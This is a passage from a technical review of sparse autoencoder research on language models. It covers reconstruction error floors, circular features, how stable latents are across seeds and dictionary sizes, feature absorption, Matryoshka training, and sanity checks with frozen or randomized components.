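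*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves a related limit for dictionaries whose directions are all at right angles. If variation is spread evenly over d dimensions, k active latents can capture at most about k·ln(d)/d of it, or about 3% when k = 32 and d = 10,000.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error vectors. They used public JumpReLU dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and public top-k dictionaries (k = 50) for Llama 3.1 8B. For each dictionary, they fitted a linear map from the hidden state x to the error x − x̂, then tested it on new tokens.

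If the autoencoder has no latent for a feature, that feature's whole contribution stays in the error. If a weighted sum of x's entries gives the feature's strength, a linear map can predict this contribution, so missing features should make the error predictable. Linear maps explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vectors, and a separate linear fit explained 70 to 95% of the variation in their squared length. Larger dictionaries also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did.

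By contrast, the part of the error that no linear map predicts, which they call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of the Gemma models as dictionaries grew at the same L0, and fell as L0 rose. In some other layers, it shrank somewhat with dictionary size. The middle-layer pattern matches the floor in the GPT-4 formula. However, the evidence for it comes from JumpReLU dictionaries, because the Llama collection has only two sizes per layer.

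One possible cause is the amortisation gap, the extra error from an encoder that picks latents in a single pass. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a stronger search over the same dictionary. The total error fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed, so the amortisation gap is not the main cause.

They also trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the other, and its latents scored about five points lower for interpretability. These differences are modest, but they count against the idea that nonlinear error consists of ordinary features that a larger dictionary would capture. Both parts increased the language model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so nonlinear error is not harmless noise either.

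Some of the trouble may come from signals present on most tokens. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, Gao's team found two latents that track a token's position in the text, active on about 40% and 35% of tokens. Such latents take up places in the top k almost constantly. Many frequently active latents also had a partner pointing in the opposite direction, which the team attributed to a failure of training.

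Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, disagree with that diagnosis. They removed the directions of the frequently active latents from Gemma 2 2B's hidden states and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned hardly any frequently active latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of rarer latents did not have this effect. Some frequently active latents come in pairs, because a latent's strength cannot be negative and a quantity that varies in both directions along a line therefore needs two. Ablating one pair lowered the uncertainty of the model's predictions, so at least some of these signals affect what the model predicts. A sparse code can represent them, but they take up some of its few active latents on many tokens.

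### Features that need more than one dimension

Another possibility is that some features are not single directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) say a feature needs several dimensions if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude would not meet this definition if they varied independently, and dog breeds would not meet it because a dog has only one breed. A circle meets it because knowing a point's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to two values, so the coordinates are neither independent nor mutually exclusive.

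To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar decoder directions and examined each group's reconstructions separately. In GPT-2, the reconstructions from one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle. Two other groups gave similar circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Out of 1,000 groups, the days group ranked 9th on the researchers' measure of irreducibility, the months group 28th and the years group 15th.

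The researchers then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the hidden state to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a prompt about the other day. They found few other interpretable examples and do not know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

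A dictionary can cover a circle with ordinary latents. If m directions are evenly spaced around the circle and the nearest one is active, the average error is 6% of the squared length for m = 7 and 0.6% for m = 24. The error falls to a quarter each time m doubles, so a circle alone can't produce a floor of 20%. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, likewise notes that curvature alone does not imply a permanent error, and describes the origin of the floor as unresolved.

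Curved features may do more harm to a dictionary's coverage of other features than to its reconstruction error. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models training as allocating latents among features. Adding a latent to a common curved feature reduces the error a little on many tokens, while adding one for a rare feature reduces it a lot on a few. If the gain from adding latents to the curved feature falls slowly enough, they go there instead of to rare features. In one simulation with a single curved feature, a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

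Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real dictionaries have this problem. When they let the distance from the centre vary as well as the angle, their autoencoders soon stopped adding useful latents, which would avoid it. If the problem does occur in real dictionaries, Templeton's estimate that a billion live latents would capture concepts occurring once in a billion tokens is too optimistic.

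Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how trained dictionaries divide up curved features in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared five kinds of autoencoder, including top-k. The tidiest way to represent a curved feature would be with a few latents that together span it and are always active with it. Another would be to use one latent per region. The dictionaries fell in between, using many overlapping latents. For years, some latents responded to the decade and others to the last digit, so the latter fired on years ten apart. The label for each latent may be accurate, but no single latent shows that the model has arranged the years along a curve.

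Later work has weakened the claim that the model computes with the circles themselves. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B. However, the shifts for clock times were at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

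Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Seven latents, one for each day, would then describe them fairly well. Weekdays are discrete, so the result may not extend to something continuous like colour.

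In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced how the same model calculates with months. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 using its mechanism for ordinary sums, then converts 14 to February, rather than adding around a circle of twelve. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, since moving the state to another month's position would still change the number that goes into the sum. The model would then use the circle to store the month and do the arithmetic elsewhere.

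## Retraining the dictionary: do the same features return?

If a language model has one definite set of features, two dictionaries trained on the same hidden states should find roughly the same directions. Top-k autoencoders do worse on this test than one might expect, given that Bricken and colleagues had found similar latents even in two separately trained transformers. The result also depends on dictionary size and k.

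### A new random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two top-k autoencoders on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Both had 32,768 latents and differed only in their random starting weights.

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one dictionary might correspond to latent 9,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose paired latents across the two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They paired encoder directions and decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

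By this definition, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. A cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees, is well above chance. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given one would have a cosine of only about 0.15. The cosines also formed two groups, one high and one low, so most latents had either a close counterpart in the other dictionary or no similar one.

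With seven more seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. This share fell as seeds were added, but the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Many unmatched latents had accurate labels, though shared latents had better detection scores on average. One unmatched latent, with a detection score of 0.87, fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The algorithm paired it with a latent that fires on characters inside longer words, at a cosine similarity of about 0.1. A single training run therefore misses describable properties that another run finds.

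The overlap between dictionaries trained from different seeds rose with longer training and fell with more latents or a larger k. It was 30% for dictionaries with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. On GPT-2, autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than top-k ones. The three founding studies used that penalty, so their dictionaries are probably less sensitive to the seed than those of Gao and colleagues.

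In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) found a wider range of overlap for top-k dictionaries, from 71% in Pythia-1.4B to 9% in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained on only 100 to 150 million tokens, which probably explains part of the low figure. They suspected that text unfamiliar to the language model causes the instability. In Pythia-2.8B, overlap was 29% when they trained on text the model had generated and 13% when they trained on a collection of instructions. But ordinary text from the Pile gave slightly more overlap than self-generated text in all five models they compared, so unfamiliar text can't be the main cause.

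A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct hidden states well before its latents have settled. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) kept the settings fixed and varied the amount of training data. On Qwen3-8B, a BatchTopK autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens came within half a percentage point of the loss recovered by one trained on 500 million. But only 1% of its latents matched those of the larger run by Paulo and Belrose's criterion, compared with 18% for a run on 50 million tokens. The runs may have shared their starting weights, since the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries in two of three published example pairs. If so, new seeds might lower the overlap further.

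### A stable direction or a stable space

A latent can fail to return because the second dictionary contains nothing about that latent's part of the hidden state, or because it covers the same part with different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to find out which is more common. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to that latent's own. They call a latent stable if it returned in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it returned in at most 5%.

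| Autoencoder (16,384 latents) | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| Top-k | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |

These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, partly because the criterion doesn't use the encoder and two latents can have the same partner. The dictionaries are also half the size. In both studies, top-k was less stable than an L1 penalty and became less stable as k increased. With more training, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% even with 10 billion tokens.

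Unstable latents matter less to the reconstruction than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable latents, and sets of unstable latents four times as large, which more than made up for stable latents firing about 2.4 times as often. Removing the unstable latents still reduced explained variance and harmed GPT-2's predictions much less. Unstable latents were also more likely to have labels containing the word "substring", such as 'the substring "Tor" at the start of words'. Among labels with good detection scores, 39% of those for unstable latents contained the word, compared with 11% of those for stable latents.

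Although the individual unstable directions did not return across seeds, the space they occupied did. Gerasimov and colleagues took the main axes along which one run's unstable directions vary, and found that these axes described another run's unstable directions nearly as well. Different seeds may therefore produce different axes for the same region, much as three directions in a plane can be rotated together and still reconstruct every state.

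One experiment used artificial data in 32 dimensions, made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Top-k autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the 20 in the plane returned only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was recognisable in every run.

The artificial plane has two dimensions, whereas the unstable latents in GPT-2 cover a large part of the space. Their effective dimension was about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for stable latents. Knowing that unstable latents return to the same region therefore narrows down where they will lie only modestly. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that this mechanism explains every unstable latent.

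In this setting, about half of the top-k latents are reproducible as single directions. For the unstable tenth, only the space they span is reproducible. The rest return in some runs but not in others.

Pooling several dictionaries can produce a more stable one. Gerasimov and colleagues merged near-duplicate directions from independent runs, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and trained briefly starting from these. The resulting dictionary reconstructed about as well as an ordinary one and had slightly better automated interpretability scores. But during the brief training some latents drifted towards directions that recur less often, so the less reproducible directions must help with reconstruction.

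### A larger dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, studied how dictionaries change with size. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Their eight main dictionaries, for one layer of GPT-2, ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents and used a sparsity penalty instead of top-k. Dictionaries of the same size shared 94% of their latents, so the seed alone does not explain the differences between sizes.

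Leask and colleagues' first method, stitching, adds a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Latents whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller dictionary tended to lower the error, so they used that cut-off to classify latents as novel.

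When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger one were novel, and adding them all to the smaller one reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary has no similar latent, and its reconstructions are noticeably worse where this one fires. So small dictionaries are incomplete, as Templeton's group had also found when larger dictionaries added latents for rarer concepts.

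The larger dictionary's other latents overlap with latents in the smaller one. Replacing the old latents with the new ones usually reduced the number of active latents. Some of the new latents are parts of an old one that has split, as with Bricken's base64 latents. Others resemble several old latents, which suggests that the larger dictionary has combined them.

Sparsity encourages latents that combine features, as in Bricken's example of "the" in physics. Leask and colleagues imagine a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, but nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", need only one active.

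To look for such combinations in GPT-2, they trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" rebuilds each direction from about four of 2,304 meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

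The meta-latents explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, far more than the roughly 5% of a random direction that the best four of 2,304 other random directions would capture in this space. The remaining 45% could include whatever is specific to Einstein. The breakdown shows that "Einstein" is a poor candidate for an indivisible feature, but it doesn't show that the model assembles Einstein from these parts, because related concepts tend to have similar directions anyway.

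Bricken and colleagues conjectured that larger dictionaries add detail to a smaller one's summary. Leask and colleagues find that larger dictionaries also add missing information and combine features that a smaller dictionary kept separate, so no size is simply the most accurate. But they studied only two small models, and none of their dictionaries came close to the size of Templeton's.

### A k that is too small

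Most studies treat k as a free choice that trades reconstruction accuracy against the number of active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that the wrong k makes an autoencoder learn the wrong directions. They made artificial data from five perpendicular features, with two present on average, and made feature 0 more likely to appear with each of the others. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an average of two active latents learned all five features exactly. They then started another autoencoder from this correct solution but allowed it an average of only 1.8 active latents. Training moved it away from the solution, and the latents for the other four features each added some of feature 0's direction to their own. When feature 0 was instead less likely to appear with the others, those latents added a negative amount of it.

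A two-feature case shows why. Suppose features 1 and 2 are perpendicular, each has strength 1 when present, and k = 1. When both are present, the autoencoder can use only latent 1 or latent 2, and a latent aligned with its feature leaves a squared error of 1. If latent 1 is tilted towards feature 2 by an angle θ, the error when both are present falls to 1 − sin 2θ, while the error when only feature 1 is present rises from 0 to sin²θ. For a small θ in radians, the first error falls by about 2θ and the second rises by only about θ², so some tilt always reduces the total error. If the two cases are equally common, the best tilt is about 32 degrees, which cuts the total error by 62%. The merged direction described earlier is an extreme result of the same effect.

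Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that when k is too small, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. In a larger simulation with 50 features, 11 of them present on average, they allowed only five active latents. The trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73 and the correct dictionary had 4.88 under the same limit, so comparing reconstruction at equal sparsity would have led to rejecting the correct dictionary.

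They regard this as a form of feature hedging. The term comes from earlier work on dictionaries with too few latents, which mix correlated features for the same reason. Too large a k also produces mixtures, but in the simulation it left many latents correct, whereas too small a k affected all of them. An autoencoder that began with too many active latents and was then reduced to 11 learned the right features, while one that began with too few never fully recovered.

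Nobody knows the right number of active latents, k, for a real model. To look for it, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, because latents that share mixed-in features point in more similar directions. In their simulations, this average was lowest at the true k. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once k fell below about 200, and single-concept probes also worked best near 200. Many public dictionaries use a k below 100. The measure is better at ruling out a small k than at finding the best one, since the curve for one Gemma layer is nearly flat over a long range. There may also be no single best k, since at 750 some of Gemma's latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed.

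Lowering k makes top-k latents more likely to return when the dictionary is retrained with a different seed, but if Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, it can also make them worse. The data contain the same correlations whatever the seed, so different runs can learn the same mixture of features. A latent that returns may therefore still be wrong, although failure to return is a reason to doubt that a latent is a unit of the model.

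### The latent that skips "short"

Feature absorption is a more specific fault that occurs when one feature implies another. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 2B to name a word's first letter and looked for latents that represent the letter. In one public JumpReLU dictionary, latent 6510 appears to mean "starts with S". It fires on most such words but not on "short", although the model can spell "short". Latent 1085, which fires only on variants of "short", fires instead.

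Latent 1085 also encodes the missing information that the word starts with S. Its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the direction of a probe for initial S, about a fifth of latent 6510's cosine. But it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510, so it adds a similar amount along the probe's direction. Ablating latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for S far more than ablating any other latent did. Ablating it had no significant effect after Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from it.

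Sparsity favors this arrangement. Let s and t be perpendicular unit vectors, with s the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short". The hidden state for "short" is s + t, while other S words contain s without t. The readable dictionary has one latent for s and one for t, and both are active on "short". The alternative replaces the latent for t with one for s + t and keeps the general latent inactive on "short". An encoder row of s − t does this for the general latent, because its dot product is 1 with s and 0 with s + t. Both dictionaries reconstruct the states perfectly, but the alternative uses one fewer latent on "short". This lowers an L1 penalty and lets a top-k autoencoder use the free slot for another latent.

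In a small simulation with four features, an autoencoder recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder learned exactly the absorbed arrangement for those two and still recovered the other two.

Splitting is less harmful than absorption. If separate latents respond to capital L and small l, a reader can identify both and combine them. With absorption, the general latent looks complete but has exceptions that its strongest examples don't reveal. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It probably explains some of the low sensitivity that Anthropic found in Claude's latents, though nobody has traced those particular failures.

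### Matryoshka training

The most developed remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. It nests smaller dictionaries within larger ones. For a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m, the first m₁ latents must reconstruct the hidden state on their own, as must the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss includes the error from each reconstruction.

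This penalizes absorption. Suppose the general latent for s is in the smallest dictionary and the latent for "short" comes later. The smallest dictionary then has to reconstruct s + t without the "short" latent. The squared error is 2 if the general latent is inactive and 1 if it is active. Early latents therefore tend to stay general, and later ones add detail.

Ghosh and colleagues' results on Qwen3-8B allow a direct comparison. All four dictionaries have 65,536 latents and 500 million tokens of training:

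| | BatchTopK, k = 80 | Matryoshka, k = 80 | BatchTopK, k = 160 | Matryoshka, k = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 12.0% | 2.6% | 12.9% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy of single-latent probes | 66.9% | 70.5% | 64.6% | 68.9% |
| Automated interpretability | 0.866 | 0.850 | 0.838 | 0.822 |
| Loss recovered | 98.9% | 98.4% | 99.1% | 98.9% |

Absorption is about four fifths lower in the Matryoshka dictionary than in the BatchTopK one. However, at k = 80 the shortfall from 100% loss recovered grows from 1.1 to 1.6 points, a small absolute change but a relative increase of almost half. Labels are also slightly less accurate. The advantage in absorption depends on the amount of training. At 50 million tokens and k = 160, the BatchTopK dictionary had less absorption than the Matryoshka one (2.1% against 4.3%), but its absorption had grown roughly sixfold by 500 million tokens.

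Matryoshka training doesn't remove absorption when very few latents are active. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, measured about 14% absorption in Pythia-160M with 20 active latents and under 3% with 160. They reduced absorption at 20 latents to 11.5% by replacing 30% of the input tokens with "..." during training, which breaks up words that usually occur together. This lowered explained variance by about one point. In Gemma 2 2B, the same change helped at 20 and 40 active latents but not at 80 or 160.

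*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting keeps the early latents general but doesn't force the same ones to return in a run with a different seed or level of sparsity.

### Useful without being unique

Given their results, Paulo and Belrose treat a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a list of the features that the model truly uses. Leask and colleagues likewise advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. How much this pragmatic view helps depends on which of the four claims about a latent one wants to keep.

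A latent can fire on only one describable kind of context, such as Supreme Court citations, whether or not training with another seed would find it. But this specificity isn't enough for monitoring. A latent used to monitor a model for deception has to fire on every kind of deception, and absorption can leave gaps that don't appear in any label. Its usefulness for monitoring therefore has to be tested on labelled examples.

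The claim about effects also holds after retraining, because clamping tests a particular direction in a particular model. If changing that direction makes the model write Arabic, retraining the autoencoder doesn't change that. But the explanation for the effect may not hold, because a latent from a dictionary with too small a k can push several correlated features at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this accounts for some of the disappointing results of steering.

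If one seed gives latents for "blue" and "square" and another gives a single latent for "blue square", both dictionaries may predict the model's behaviour, but they can't both list the units it computes with. Defending both as valid descriptions therefore means conceding that some latents are not such units. Latents that return in nearly every run remain candidates, but they still need evidence from the model's later layers, since all the runs may share the same error.

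A useful dictionary can still be incomplete. A third of the latents in one Pythia dictionary appeared in none of eight others, and doubling the size of a small GPT-2 dictionary added hundreds of new ones. Finding no latent for a dangerous behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because training with another seed or a larger dictionary might have produced one.

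## Controls with random parts and with known answers

Retraining an autoencoder can't reveal an error that occurs in every run. Researchers have tried two other checks. In one, they build artificial hidden states from known directions and count how many of those directions an autoencoder finds. In the other, they randomize part of the autoencoder, or the whole language model, and see whether the usual scores fall.

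### 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They made each artificial state by summing about 20 of these directions, with strengths close to 1. They then trained four autoencoder designs, each with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data.

When all the true directions were equally common, top-k recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of BatchTopK's decoder directions.

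An explained variance of 67% is easy to reach in such a small space. For a state of length one and 3,200 random directions unrelated to it, most dot products are around 0.1 in size, but the 20 largest average about 0.28. The sum of those 20 directions extends 20 × 0.28 = 5.6 along the state. Their components perpendicular to the state point in unrelated directions, so they add up to only about 4.3. With the best overall scaling, the sum reproduces 5.6² / (5.6² + 4.3²), or about 63%, of the state's squared length. A random dictionary can therefore do nearly as well as the three designs that failed.

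In a more realistic version, the most common directions were present in one state in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but top-k recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. In this data, the most frequent 8% of directions account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most frequent 43% account for almost 99%. The directions that top-k missed hardly affect the squared error, so training only weakly favors finding them.

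Korznikov and colleagues attribute top-k's success to its hard limit. An autoencoder that must use 20 latents on every state has fewer ways to reduce the error with wrong directions than one that only has to average 20. They did not test this explanation. The limit also doesn't fit the data exactly, because the number of directions present varies, mostly between 11 and 29.

The recovery score also measures only the decoder, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder selects the right latents. With 20 features present in 100 dimensions, the interference in an absent feature's reading is typically about 0.45. Among about 3,180 absent features, roughly 50 will have readings above 1, the typical strength of a feature that is present. If an autoencoder had the true dictionary as its decoder and the transpose as its encoder, most of the 20 latents it selects would therefore be for absent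 features.

### When there is only one right dictionary

A sparse autoencoder that misses the true directions has failed only if the data determine those directions, a property statisticians call identifiability. For sparse dictionaries, a geometric argument shows when identifiability holds.

Suppose that every state is an exact sum of two directions in a space of at least four dimensions, and that no four directions are linearly dependent. States made from d₁ and d₂ lie in one plane, states made from d₁ and d₃ lie in another, and the two planes meet only along the line of d₁. Given enough states in each plane, any other dictionary that rebuilds every state exactly from two directions must produce the same planes. Its directions must therefore lie along the same lines where the planes meet, so the dictionary is unique apart from order and scaling.

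The same argument works for larger k if no 2k directions are linearly dependent and there are enough states for every combination of k directions. It fails for the three directions in a plane with k = 2, because every pair spans the same plane. The directions of Korznikov and colleagues meet the first condition, since any 40 random directions in 100 dimensions are independent. But there are about 5 × 10⁵¹ ways to choose 20 directions from 3,200, so no dataset could cover them all. Top-k's nearly perfect recovery suggests that far fewer states are enough in practice.

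A larger problem is that the argument depends on perfect reconstruction. Many different dictionaries can explain 70% of the variance, and the argument gives no reason to prefer the true one. Korznikov and colleagues note that the general problem is also NP-hard and, under weak conditions, has no unique solution. They therefore consider the gap between reconstruction and recovery unsurprising. For real hidden states, nobody knows whether an exact sparse decomposition exists.

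### Features that overlap in meaning

Independent random features are simpler than those of a language model. The artificial data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, described earlier, adds correlations and features that are special cases of others. They used the F1 score to measure how well each latent detects its closest true feature. The score is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present), so it is high only if both are. The best design, a Matryoshka autoencoder, reached a maximum F1 of about 0.88. Probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features.

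The probes show that the states contain the information in linear form, so nonlinear features can't explain the autoencoders' lower scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the gap to the autoencoders' designs and training. Part of it comes from their choice to use far fewer latents than features, which encourages latents to mix features. Raising L0, the number of active latents, increased recall but lowered precision, so no L0 fixed both.

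Their comparison left out plain top-k, but Korznikov and colleagues ran it on the same data. With k = 20, the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest learned directions was 0.64 for top-k and 0.32 for BatchTopK. With k = 100, the averages rose to 0.83 and 0.49, even though only 34 features are present on average. This fits the earlier finding that setting k too low does more harm than setting it too high.

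The ranking of the designs is less certain. Matryoshka came last in this comparison but matched the true directions best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison. Top-k also explained more variance than BatchTopK (90% against 80% at k = 20), the reverse of the usual result on language models. The training settings may have worsened the other designs' results, in which case the hard limit does not fully explain top-k's advantage.

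### Freezing half of an autoencoder

On real hidden states there are no known answers, so Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an autoencoder scores when part of it can't learn. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder and the biases learn.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or more.
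- In the frozen encoder, the encoder rows stay random, and the decoder and the activation thresholds learn.

Two of the tests come from the benchmark *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). One measures the accuracy of a probe on the single latent that best indicates a labelled concept, such as a person's profession. The other, RAVEL, tests whether editing latents can change one fact and leave others alone. It trains a mask that selects which latents to copy from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others.

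These are the results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Version | Explained variance | Accuracy of single-latent probes | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 on automated interpretability and the soft-frozen one scored 0.88, where guessing would give 0.5. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7, but some of its latents had coherent descriptions.

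According to the paper's summary, the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. However, no single baseline matches full training on every test. The interpretability and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the probing score comes from the frozen decoder.

The scales of the tests also make the gaps look smaller than they are. Karvonen and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.65 for probes on coordinates of the residual stream at this layer. The fully trained autoencoder scores only 0.07 higher, and the soft-frozen decoder and the frozen encoder both score about 0.65. On the editing test, an intervention that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve all the other facts without changing the intended one. The frozen decoder scores 0.55,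 so it has almost no editing ability.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a later layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B. The fully trained autoencoder had significantly higher explained variance than restricted versions in all 30 comparisons, better probe accuracy in 21 and a better editing score in 20. On the later Gemma layer and on Llama, even full training gave editing scores of only 0.51 to 0.53, so near-ties in editing score there mean very little.

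### How far a soft-frozen direction can turn

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to full training, but it is also free to learn a good deal. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and t a feature's direction perpendicular to it, both of length one. The direction

w = 0.8r + 0.6t

also has length one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine with r is 0.8, so the constraint allows it, and its cosine with t is 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.6 would practically never occur by chance.

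The autoencoder also has 73,728 starting directions, and the one closest to a given feature has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. Turning that direction as far as the constraint allows, about 37 degrees, raises the cosine to 0.67, just short of the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose required to count two latents as the same.

Korznikov and colleagues interpret the result differently. They calculate that the chance that a given feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and conclude that the soft-frozen version succeeds through "vanishingly small adjustments". The calculation shows that no latent can start near a feature, but a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a turn of 37 degrees, which is not a small adjustment. They also report evidence that reconstruction improves before the directions settle. When an ordinary JumpReLU autoencoder was 5% of the way through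 training, its explained variance had already reached 0.80, against 0.86 at the end, while most of its decoder directions were still close to their starting points.

The soft-frozen version also leaves the encoder unconstrained, so a latent can learn to fire on exactly the right contexts even if its decoder direction is wrong. Automated interpretability and probing depend only on when latents fire. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, showed this by shuffling the decoder directions among the latents of a public JumpReLU autoencoder. The interpretability score stayed at 0.79 and the accuracy of five-latent probes at 0.86, but the editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The soft-frozen version's interpretability score of 0.88 is therefore no evidence about its decoder directions.

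Its editing score is more informative because editing uses the decoder. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the constraint to a cosine of 0.95, a direction could reach a cosine of at most 0.31 with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction. The editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, still well above 0.5. The trained mask can combine many latents whose directions are individually poor, so successful editing doesn't show that any one direction is right.

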